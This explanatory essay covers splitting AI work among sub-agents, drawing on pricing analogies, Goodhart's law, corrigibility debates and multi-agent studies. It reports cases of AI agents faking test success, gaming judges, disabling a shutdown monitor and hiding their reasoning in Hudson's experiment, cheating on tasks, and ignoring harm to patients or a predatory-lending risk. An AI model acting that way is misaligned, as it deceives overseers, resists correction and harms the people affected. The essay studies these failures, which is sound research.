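
| Price λ | Stairs ask for | Roof asks for | Total | L(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 46 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 44 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 46 |

The stair-builder needs to know only the rate at which the roof would gain from a little more timber, not what a roof is for. That rate holds only near the current division of timber between the stairs and the roof. If a storm damages the roof, the roof will gain more from extra timber, and a stair-builder that still uses the old rate of 4 will take too much.

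The system can find the price by trial and error. If it starts at 0 and raises the price each round by half of the excess demand, the price goes to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4. If the corrections are too large, the price never settles. For example, changing it by twice the excess demand makes it jump between 0 and 8 forever. *Integrating Learning and Optimization for Open Transport Capacity Pooling under Disruption* (2026) proves that a more careful version of this procedure reaches the best prices for companies that share transport capacity. The proof requires, among other conditions, a fixed set of participants that each solve their own problem exactly.

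### When prices fail

Prices worked for the timber partly because the parts could buy any fraction of a unit and gained less from each additional one. Suppose instead that two identical staircases are worth 10 each, that each needs exactly 4 units, and that 6 units are available. Both builders buy at any price below 2.50 and neither buys at any higher price, although the best plan is to build one staircase. The lowest value of L(λ) is 15, but no real plan is worth more than 10. Such gaps are a known limitation in practical planning. *Certified-Gap Dual-Price Policies for Real-Time Truckload Bid Acceptance with Relocating, Clock-Constrained Resources* (2026) uses prices to calculate a ceiling on what a fleet of trucks could earn, and *Temporal and Spatial Decomposition for Prospective Studies in Energy Systems under Uncertainty* (2025) uses them to calculate a floor on the cost of running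 an energy system. In both cases, there may be no plan that reaches the bound.

Each part's demand must also be independent of what the others buy. Suppose the stair-builder values oak at 5 if the floor is also oak, and at nothing otherwise, while the floor-layer values oak at 5 only if the stairs are made of something else. At any price between 0 and 5, the floor-layer buys oak when the stairs are pine, so the stair-builder buys oak to match. The floor-layer then stops buying oak, the stair-builder does the same, and the cycle starts again. At a price above 5 the cycle stops, but only because neither buys oak, even though an oak floor with pine stairs would have been worth 5. Since no price leads the two to settle on that combination, one part has to decide about both.

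Dependence can also lead to inaction instead of a cycle. If stairs and an upper floor are each worthless without the other, neither builder buys anything unless it expects the other to buy too. *ZEBRA* (2026) deals with this general kind of dependence, where several phases of an AI system's work combine into one result. It uses a separate solver, which can evaluate the phases together, to divide the budget among them.

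A planner that uses prices only in its own calculations can trust the demands it calculates, but sub-agents that report their own demands may have a reason to misstate them. If the stair-builder knows that asking for less will lower the price, the best request for itself is 2⅔ units. The price then falls from 4 to 1⅓, and the stair-builder's net gain (the value of the stairs minus what it pays) rises from 16 to 21⅓, but the total value of the house falls from 44 to about 40.4.

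Something like this happens in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), where AI agents bid for steps of a larger task. The agents learned to profit by shading their bids. More competition reduced these profits and made the agents' work more accurate, but the system failed with too little competition. The paper leaves collusion for future work. Its agents also did not plan far ahead, and agents in a real system may be more strategic.

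Finally, prices protect only the things they are attached to. A stair-builder that pays for timber will still block a doorway if doing so has no price, unless its subgoal implicitly rules out such side effects. A planner can add a price for a harm without anyone else's agreement, but it has to notice the harm first, and some harms are hard to price. Losing the neighbors' trust is one example, because their trust may depend on how they interpret a long series of small decisions.

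### Doing the job or seeming to

Exit values and prices both depend on the larger system having accurate information about what a part has done. That information often has to come from the part's report or from a check the part can anticipate. MIRI therefore asks how a system can, without passing along the entire overall goal, get a part to do a task rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing it.

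This is a case of Goodhart's law. *Maestro Order* (2026), which describes software for coordinating AI models, explains the law as a measure's ceasing to track what it was meant to track once something optimizes it directly. Suppose the house-building system pays a part 10 for any staircase that an inspector approves. A sound staircase costs the part 5, and one that only looks sound costs it 1. The part earns 5 by building the sound one. If the inspector approves a sham with probability p, building a sham earns

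10p − 1,

which is more than 5 whenever p is above 0.6. A fine of 10 for every sham that the inspector catches raises the threshold to 0.8. Correct exit values don't help here, because the part collects the value of the staircase that the inspector thinks it built.

AI developers have already met this problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026) had an AI agent write both practice tasks and the tests for grading them, but the agent often wrote a short script that reported success instead of running real tests. The developers added a second model to read each test and the record of what the test did. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), an agent trained against an automatic judge learned to get passes it hadn't earned. Neither agent needed any concept of deceiving someone, because the shortcut passed the check with less work or brought more reward.

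*Maestro Order* recommends checks that are reliable no matter who produced the work, such as running a program or verifying a proof. For stairs, such a check would be piling sandbags on them, since nothing the builder argues can change whether the steps hold. Asking another model to review the result is less reliable. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), models reviewing finished software barely beat chance. A load test measures only strength, though, so somebody still has to judge whether the stairs are too steep for carrying laundry. A part that optimizes hard to pass the load test may neglect everything else.

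### When one part outgrows another

Suppose the inspector approves half of all shams, so the stair-builder makes sound stairs. Engineers then replace the model that runs the stair-builder with a more capable one, leaving the goal, the payments and the inspector unchanged. The new model's shams pass nine times in ten, which is above both thresholds, so shams now pay better than sound stairs even with the fine.

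MIRI calls the missing property robustness to relative scale, meaning that a design keeps working when some parts become much more capable than others. It is one of three related properties. A design robust to scaling up still behaves well when the whole system gets better at optimizing. One way to check this is to imagine that the system really maximizes its objective. A design robust to scaling down fails safely when the system can only approximate what it is supposed to do.

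A strong checker can also be a problem. A generative adversarial network trains one neural network to produce fake images and another to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Training can fail if one gets too far ahead. For example, if the judging network rejects every fake with complete confidence, the other may get no useful information about which fakes were better.

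MIRI advises against designs that depend on outsmarting their own intelligent parts, unless there is a strong explanation of why this will always be possible. Such an explanation exists for some subgoals, such as proving a theorem, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. Parts that negotiate contracts or design experiments are harder cases, because judging their work well may take nearly the same abilities as doing it. *Maestro Order* similarly warns that if AI models' ability to produce work improves faster than others' ability to check it, checking will limit what the whole system can reliably do.

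### Goal displacement in organizations

In human organizations, subgoals can replace the overall goal even when everyone knows what that goal is. The sociologist Robert Merton calls this the displacement of goals in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). In his account, officials first follow rules to serve the organization's purposes and later come to value the rules themselves, so that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value".

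Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen needed five years of continuous residence in the United States to become a citizen. The naturalization bureau ruled that the Antarctic voyage had interrupted this period, although he had traveled on an American ship with an American expedition.

Merton traces such cases to the same discipline that makes organizations efficient. An organization needs its officials to behave reliably, so it encourages a stronger devotion to rules than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than it needs to be. The officials then apply the rules even in cases the people who wrote them never foresaw. Promotion by seniority and colleagues' sense of common interest add to the effect.

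The comparison with software is loose, because Merton's explanation depends on human feelings such as pride and loyalty. Still, it suggests that telling a part what its subgoal is for may not be enough if everything else about its situation rewards the subgoal alone. Merton's officials also sometimes used their knowledge against the people they served. When a newly elected superior failed to respect their status, they might withhold information or bring more documents than the superior could sign, let alone read.

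## Does treating a goal as a means make its pursuer safer?

Merton's officials caused harm by treating a means as an end. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (January 2025) that an agent pursuing a goal only as a means has built-in reasons to avoid causing damage. If they are right, a stair-building sub-agent is dangerous mainly when it treats stairs as an end, and it would be much safer if it wanted them only for the sake of the house.

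### Cocoa, eggs and clean plates

Suppose someone's only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. They don't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake comes out. But they have no cocoa, so they have to go and buy some. If the oven melts while they are at the shop, or they smash the eggs in their hurry to leave, there will be no cake. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore has unstated limits, because they have to get it without ruining anything else the cake needs.

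Wentworth and Lorell then imagine a chef whose only terminal goal is a restaurant's long-term success. Baking a cake is now a means to that goal. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so there is reason to spare any tool or ingredient that another dish might need. Other chefs also use the kitchen, so after using some eggs, the chef should put the rest where the others will look or tell them where the eggs are. Instrumental goals thus give an agent reasons to be predictable and open as well as careful. Wentworth and Lorell think this sounds a lot like corrigibility, an agent's willingness to be corrected, redirected or shut down by whoever it works for.

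By the same reasoning, instrumental convergence also has a more hopeful side. Clean plates help with almost every dish. Suppose that hoarding three spare plates raises the chance of finishing the cake on time from 98% to 99%, but lowers the chance for each of three other orders from 98% to 80%. A chef who cares only about the cake will hoard the plates, but one who cares about the whole restaurant will leave them, because hoarding gains an average of 0.01 on-time orders and loses 0.54.

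The argument so far gives the chef a reason to respect only goals that serve the restaurant, so the chef might still cheat a taxi driver in another city. Extending it further relies on a conjecture. If nearly everything people do in the kitchen depends on the same few resources, a chef who keeps those resources available will rarely get in anyone's way, whatever their terminal goals. If the wider world is similar, an agent could avoid most interference in the same way, without knowing anyone's terminal goal. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the agent might not need a terminal goal of its own either.

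In the discussion that followed, Wentworth described each subgoal as an optimization problem with constraints. In symbols, an agent with subgoal i would choose a plan x to

maximize V_i(x) subject to C_1(x) ≤ 0, …, C_m(x) ≤ 0,

where V_i measures progress on the subgoal and each C limits interference with something that other subgoals need. The conjecture is that roughly the same constraints appear for many different subgoals and terminal goals.

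### Why the chefs cooperate

Max Harms, who also works on corrigibility, agrees that a system pursuing a terminal goal needs to be able to stop and change its subprocesses without watching them constantly, and that this puts pressure on any agent-like subprocess to accept correction. But he thinks this matters little unless people can build an AI that remains like a limb of theirs even when it is vastly more powerful than they are.

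Harms also argues that the chefs cooperate because they know they are working toward the same end, as any two agents with a shared end would, and not because they treat their goals as means. This seems right about the restaurant. The person buying cocoa avoids damaging the oven because they want the cake to get made. If the cake didn't matter, wanting cocoa would give them no reason to protect the oven. An agent without a terminal goal would need another source of constraints.

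Another commenter explained the cake example differently, arguing that a higher goal usually produces many subgoals, none important enough to override the others. If so, a subgoal becomes dangerous again when it matters much more than the rest. For example, if one critic's dinner will decide whether the restaurant survives, the chef who cooks it has good reason to take everyone else's plates.

Harms predicted that an agent without a terminal goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since these are useful for almost anything, and would learn to guard them from people. Wentworth replied that Harms was thinking about sub-agents, but the proposal is about subgoals and their constraints. An agent that respected the constraints could build batteries on a huge scale only if that didn't interfere with other plans, and it would make the batteries easy for others to use.

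In his reply, Wentworth explains what the constraints would forbid, but not why an agent would obey them. It might obey because its developers trained it to, and then it wouldn't need to share anyone's goals. But the developers would have to know what the constraints are and make the training work, and the restaurant story doesn't show how to do either.

A related argument is that capable minds already contain such constraints. Suppose someone wants to dry a sweater so they can look nice tonight, but the dryer would shrink it. A part of the mind responsible only for drying the sweater could resolve the conflict by deleting the goal of looking nice. A mind whose parts often did this couldn't carry out complicated plans, so something must prevent it in minds that can. One reply is that people don't have a separate part for each goal. They may move their attention around a single plan, as they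 would around a large painting. If so, the fact that people don't delete their goals this way is weak evidence about systems that do have separate parts.

### Checking each action or limiting actions in advance

After Wentworth's reply, Harms distinguished two ways to stop a subgoal from damaging the final goal. For example, a paperclip company building factories shouldn't ruin its ability to make paperclips in the process. It can check each action against the final goal before taking it, or it can restrict the builders in advance to local, reversible actions and then let them work.

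Checking actions against a final goal gets harder when many parts work at once, because the number of possible combinations of their actions multiplies. Suitable limits let each part plan separately. An agent without a final goal would have nothing to check against, so it would have to rely on limits.

Harms thinks such limits usually either fail to prevent harm or prevent useful work. A stair-builder that may take only reversible actions can't cut a board, and one with an exception for boards can cut up those meant for the kitchen floor. Harms would rather have an agent with a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, which stops and asks when an action might be less reversible than that. But such an agent needs someone it can ask, and an agent that only obeys constraints may not be working for anyone. Harms guesses that a simple version of the proposal would leave an agent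 effectively paralyzed, but is interested in using the idea to generate rules of thumb or training examples for corrigible agents.

Wentworth answered that he had used hard limits only to illustrate the idea, and accepted another commenter's suggestion that shadow prices could serve the same purpose. In that version, many different goals would lead to similar ways of dividing up rights to use things, and a corrigible agent would respect those rights.

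Another commenter pointed out that restaurants sometimes have to close for renovation. Suppose a restaurant earns $1,000 a day, closes for 30 days to add tables, and then earns $1,400 a day. Leaving aside the cost of the work, the extra $400 a day makes up for the lost $30,000 in 75 days. But no chef can cook there during the closure. Progress toward a final goal sometimes requires setbacks like this, so an agent that never made other subgoals harder would never renovate.

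An agent guided by prices can renovate, because it can weigh the $30,000 against the later gain. But someone has to know how much the extra tables are worth to the restaurant, and that requires knowing the final goal. So it is harder to see how prices could work for an agent that has no final goal and doesn't know anyone else's.

The renovation example is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that well-made sub-agents accept correction. A chef who cooks only to help the restaurant has no reason to resist the closure, but a chef who needs the wages does. One participant in the discussion similarly argued that we should expect a well-built subprocess to allow shutdown and not to subvert the level above it, but shouldn't assume that it will have every other property people want from corrigibility.

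### Outsiders and opponents

The constraints protect others only if those others need the same things as the agent's own subgoals, so someone still has to decide whose plans count. One commenter recalled a camping trip where a friend started playing dance music at full volume in the middle of the night. The commenter's friends thought it was harmless because nobody else was nearby, but the commenter worried about the animals asleep in the trees. Another commenter noted that a chef's constraints do little to keep a kitchen livable for cockroaches.

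The argument is also weaker when agents are opponents. In war or law enforcement, one side often wants the other's plan to fail. Each side has reasons to hide what it is doing and to deny the other resources, which is the opposite of how the chefs behave. Another commenter thinks the reasoning fails as soon as one agent gains a decisive advantage, because nobody else's goals can then constrain it.

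It is also unclear how many needs are shared. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses Gallow's work to argue that the case for expecting AI to seek power requires substantial assumptions about what AI systems are like and what they want. Wentworth and Lorell's argument also depends on convergence, so it probably requires such assumptions too. These assumptions are easier to justify for a kitchen or a building site, where we know roughly what everyone is doing, than for the whole world.

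People's goals can also change. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (May 2026) points out that human goals are partly undetermined and easy to manipulate, and that it is very hard to draw a principled line between advice and manipulation. A stair-builder that must not obstruct the client's plans could talk the client into wanting a grander staircase and then help build it.

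Some commenters doubted that an agent with only instrumental goals makes sense. One suggested drawing each goal as a point with arrows to the goals it serves. If no goal is final, the arrows must form loops, so that the agent does A to do B and B to do A. People come close to this in video games when they kill monsters to gain experience and gain experience to get better at killing monsters, although they also want the feeling of achievement. Such a loop can still be unsafe. An agent could earn money to build robots and build robots to earn money, which is close to what Harms predicted.

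Wentworth and Lorell suggested that theorists choose a class of optimization problems, divide the problems into parts, write down the constraints on each part and look for patterns that recur in other classes. They also suggested training a system to solve problems alongside many copies of itself, to see whether it learns to treat its goals as means. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal version or an experimental test of their proposal. Harms's alternative, making corrigibility an agent's only goal, had also led to essentially no experiments when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025.

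### Wanting helpers that accept correction

Rubi Hudson makes a more limited claim about sub-agents in *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), a response to a 2015 MIRI paper that lists five requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent should shut down when properly asked, not try to prevent its shutdown, not try to cause it, not create new agents that lack corrigibility, and otherwise pursue some goal. Hudson argues that only the rule against preventing shutdown is "anti-natural", meaning hard to express as a ranking of final outcomes.

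Suppose an agent values finished stairs at 10 and being shut down before finishing at 0. It then has a reason to prevent shutdown. If its designers raise the value of being shut down to 12, it has a reason to provoke shutdown instead. It is indifferent only if the two values are exactly equal, so even a small error in setting them gives it a reason to prevent or provoke shutdown.

The rule against creating incorrigible agents is different because an ordinary goal can rank creating one very low, as it can other terrible outcomes. Hudson compares it to starting a nuclear war or steering an asteroid into the Earth. An AI that doesn't resist correction itself could simply want its helpers to accept correction too, so corrigibility in a sub-agent is not unnatural in this sense.

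This claim is about what a goal can express, and it doesn't guarantee that the helpers will turn out as intended. A house-building system might want a correctable stair-builder and still train one that resists correction. The claim also doesn't cover mesa-optimizers, which nobody decides to create. The general solution the essay suggests for this class of disasters is to make an AI prefer low-impact, reversible actions, but Hudson accepts that researchers don't yet know how to do that.

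### Constructing a goal that accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, ICML 2026) addresses the harder requirement by describing a way to turn almost any goal into one that gives an agent no reason to resist updates, including shutdown and changes to its goal.

In the main example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. It can refuse the request, or it can first make a detour to press a button that prevents such requests. The transformation gives the agent a free way to refuse updates, so the detour is no longer worth the time. It then scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, whether or not the agent actually refuses them. Finally, it adds a small bonus δ for accepting. The new score is

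R(s, a) = Q(s, a with updates refused) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

where Q is the expected long-term reward under the original goal for taking action a in situation s. The table shows the effect with invented scores and a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Score under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
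| Press the button first, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown requests. It tries only to maximize the score of its current action, Q, so it has no reason to protect its ability to pursue the goal later. It can still act sensibly over long periods because Q already includes the action's long-term consequences.

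Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to the agent having a particular goal. The proof also requires that the agent can refuse updates without any loss, and that every other way of preventing them involves at least a small loss. Hudson also proves that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal performs better. These results assume that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal is. People may treat agents differently depending on their goals, but Hudson expects them to cooperate more with corrigible ones.

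An extended version covers sub-agents. It also lets the agent refuse, without penalty, updates to any agents it creates, and it penalizes the agent for creating agents that are incorrigible or that would create incorrigible agents themselves. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them. The proof assumes a known list of actions that would create such agents. Hudson doesn't define this list in general, but suggests approximating it for now with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

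*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses another method, which separates safety from the task reward and gives safety priority. Neither method formalizes Wentworth and Lorell's idea, since neither gets its safety from treating a goal as a means.

Hudson tested the transformation in two simple grid simulations. In one, agents with the transformed goal usually went to the target and accepted legitimate shutdown requests, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the other, an agent picked fruit and could receive an update to leave unripe fruit alone. Agents with the transformed goal came closest to the intended behavior, though large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well.

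Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time on average. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. This shows that models can follow such a goal when the prompt describes it, but not that training would reliably give them one.

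The models still cheated 92.2% of the time with the transformed goal. Hudson intended this, having designed the transformation to preserve the original goal and remove only the resistance to updates. A stair-builder with a transformed goal would let the client cancel the stairs. But if its original goal didn't include preserving the kitchen floor, it would still take boards from there, and it might cut them before anyone told it to stop.

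## What happens when today's AI agents divide up a task?

Hudson's models followed a goal described in a prompt, and developers already direct many sub-agents the same way. One language model takes a request, writes instructions for copies of itself or for cheaper models, and combines their results. People create these sub-agents deliberately and can read their instructions, messages and actions, so it is fairly easy to check whether a part with a subgoal harms the whole and to investigate why.

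### From one request to nine agents

Most systems that divide a task among AI agents have a lead and several workers. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 post by Anthropic, describes one that answers research questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains that the lead analyzes the question, plans an approach and starts workers that search in parallel. The workers filter their findings and pass the essentials back. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, a German account of the same system, the lead has to give each worker a clear goal, an exact task description and definite limits. Otherwise workers duplicate each other's searches or get lost in details.

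Each worker has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. A worker therefore starts with whatever the lead wrote for it and the files it can open. It doesn't receive the lead's reasoning, and it may never receive the original request.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show where the purpose of a task can get lost. The task is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

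No program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and 95% of 28 means catching at least 27. Even a program that treated nobody else would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

A program limited to $1,000 can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases. Somebody has to decide how much money is worth spending to miss fewer cases.

A single agent makes that decision itself. In the team version, a project manager reads the task, looks through the existing code and divides the work into eight modules, one for each coder. One coder might clean up the patient records while another writes the rule that turns a risk estimate into "treat" or "discharge". The coders share a folder but can't message each other.

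The purpose can be lost when the manager writes the subtasks. "Write a function that returns treat or discharge" describes a module correctly but doesn't mention how bad a missed case is. The purpose can also be lost during the work, if a coder notices that the program sends sick patients home but does nothing because it has already finished its assigned module. And it can be lost when the modules are combined, because each may pass its own test while the whole program misses half of the cases, and it may be nobody's job to run the whole program on real records.

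### A thousand agents and one theorem

The purpose of some tasks is much easier to preserve when agents divide the work. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher and dozens of agents produced the proof in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic's technical account, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

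Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful team used Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Martin and colleagues then gave a newer model the same theorem without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. One lead agent and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the first run. Each had its own virtual machine, and all shared a database and a store of finished proofs. They took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team and produced a proof one-seventh as long. The comparison somewhat favors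 the second team, because it had a better model and started with part of the first team's work.

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT, describes how AI agents divided up the work of reconstructing a proof of Fermat's theorem. In the first ten minutes, the lead agent set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each statement. After 27 minutes, they had proved three. The lead then set aside 47 statements that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. Later, helpers increasingly wrote their own subtasks and took them on without waiting for the lead.

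The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. About 750 helpers broke it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished it at hour 28.4, and the whole proof passed Lean's check 18 minutes later.

The purpose of a task can get lost at any of ten levels of delegation, but this is less of a problem in theorem proving than in most tasks. A lemma's statement specifies exactly what the rest of the proof needs from it, so any two valid proofs of the lemma have nearly the same exit value. Lean rejects an invalid proof however convincing the helper's report is. If a helper proves a true lemma that doesn't help, the proof one level up fails, so the team finds out.

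### What teams gain and what they cost

The Fermat runs show what teams can do, but measuring the gain from dividing a task requires a comparison with a single agent. In Anthropic's internal tests of its research system, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent. However, such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and The Decoder reports that token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from doing more work rather than from dividing it.

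To separate the two effects, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams given the same total budget. It tests a single agent and four team designs on six benchmarks, using up to nine models, for 260 combinations in all. The table shows the results for five of the benchmarks as changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
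|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth set of tasks, which involved using the command line, agents that worked separately did 2% better than a single agent, and a team with a coordinator did 19% worse than a single agent.

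Financial analysis divides well because several agents can search news and company filings at the same time, but crafting in Minecraft does not. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. One coordinated team assigned the recipe lookup, an inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the crafting agent was needed, and the messages between the agents used up budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

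Teams also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. A coordinator that checked the workers' output helped contain mistakes. By a measure based on the agents' logs, separate workers multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2, and coordinated ones by 4.4. But teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The strongest models in these tests were GPT-5 and its contemporaries, but newer models show a similar pattern. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a programming benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant.

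The AI company Cohere found a clearer benefit when it had agents rebuild 200 programs that they could run but whose code they could not read. According to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, a Japanese report on the study, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 52.1% of the hidden tests and a team passed 61.8%. When Cohere told both to investigate and plan first, then write the code, then check it, the single agent improved to 57.7% and the team to only 63.1%. Better instructions therefore gave the single agent more than half of the improvement that came from using a team, and a team cost four to seven times as much.

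Cohere also tested which stages to delegate. Teams that used workers only to investigate and plan scored 63.6% for $249, while teams that used them at every stage scored about the same, 63.2%, for $510. Investigation divides well here because each worker can try out a different part of the unfamiliar program and report a few facts. Adding workers to write code only split the plan into smaller pieces.

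There is no single best team size either. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. As teams grew beyond that, both total token use and use per agent rose. The Fermat team was more than a hundred times larger, but it had thousands of exactly stated subtasks and a computer to check each one.

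### Three explanations for a blocked doorway

A team can also finish its task and still produce a bad result. Suppose a team of agents designs a house, and the stairs block a doorway. The table gives three possible explanations, each with a remedy that should work if that explanation is right.

| Explanation | What happened | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The stair agent never saw the floor plan | Giving it the floor plan |
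| Mistaken handover | The agent saw the doorway but took it to be someone else's job, or its warning got lost | Making one agent responsible for the whole house |
| Pursuit of the subgoal against the whole | The agent understood the problem and hid it, because moving the stairs would delay them | Checks that don't rely on the agent's own reports |

The finished house looks the same in all three cases, but only the third involves the kind of sub-agent that Demski and Garrabrant worried about. Trying the remedies one at a time can help distinguish the explanations, and Srinivasan and colleagues did roughly this with the sepsis program.

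### Nobody's job

They ran the task about 30 times for each model and team design. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

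A team that misses more sepsis cases also spends less money, so it is partly just striking a different balance between catching sepsis and saving money. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance as the right one because it reflects how one fully informed decision-maker would choose. To find out whether the team chose its balance at all, they had another model read the agents' logs and record whether any agent tested the whole program on real records, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Some agents noticed the harm but ignored it, explained it away or passed it on.

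Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to help in an emergency when others present could help instead. The next table compares various changes with the ordinary team, averaged over models. The last column shows how much of each difference remains after a statistical model adjusts for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Change to the ordinary team | Additional sepsis cases caught (points) | Remaining difference (points) |
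|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Write a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Appoint a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead is one of the eight coders. The manager makes this coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and lets it change any file. Before dividing the work, the manager also writes the safety document, a statement of what the whole program must achieve, and gives it to every coder. Using both was the most reliable remedy in both tasks, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

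Several plausible remedies did not reliably help. The researchers had coders review each other's work, appointed separate reviewers, and had the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't close the gap in the sepsis task, but giving one coder that responsibility often did.

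These results mostly favor the second explanation. The agents knew about both goals, and a document that spelled out the safety goal barely changed how often they tested the program. The document seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious about their own modules, so better information accounts for some of the gap. But naming someone to look after the whole program helped more, largely by getting it tested and repaired. The coders usually failed by doing only what the manager asked, whereas fighting for a module at the patients' expense would have required them to do more than that.

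The model that labeled the logs had each program's final results before it read the logs, which may have biased its labels, though it had to support each one with a quotation. The statistical adjustment also can't prove that testing causes better results. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The effect of appointing a safety lead is stronger evidence, because the researchers chose which teams had one.

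An earlier study by Shen and colleagues covered the same two software tasks and ten consulting tasks. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a task in which a bank asks for ways to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it identified this as predatory lending, and it scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team of agents designed a campaign aimed at low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Agents doing research or financial projections concentrated on those jobs, and some ignored emails that raised ethical concerns or left the senders out of later conversations.

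### What the failure lists can tell

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues read logs from seven software frameworks for running teams of agents and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 200 logs, poor specifications accounted for 41.8% of failures, problems between agents for 36.9%, and poor checking of results for 21.3%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a larger collection from the same project, with more than 1,600 labeled logs.

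Specification problems correspond roughly to missing information, and many of the problems between agents are handover mistakes. Cemri and colleagues call the second group "inter-agent misalignment", which includes restarting a conversation and losing its content, failing to ask about an unclear instruction, and wandering off the task. The term doesn't mean that the agents had opposing goals.

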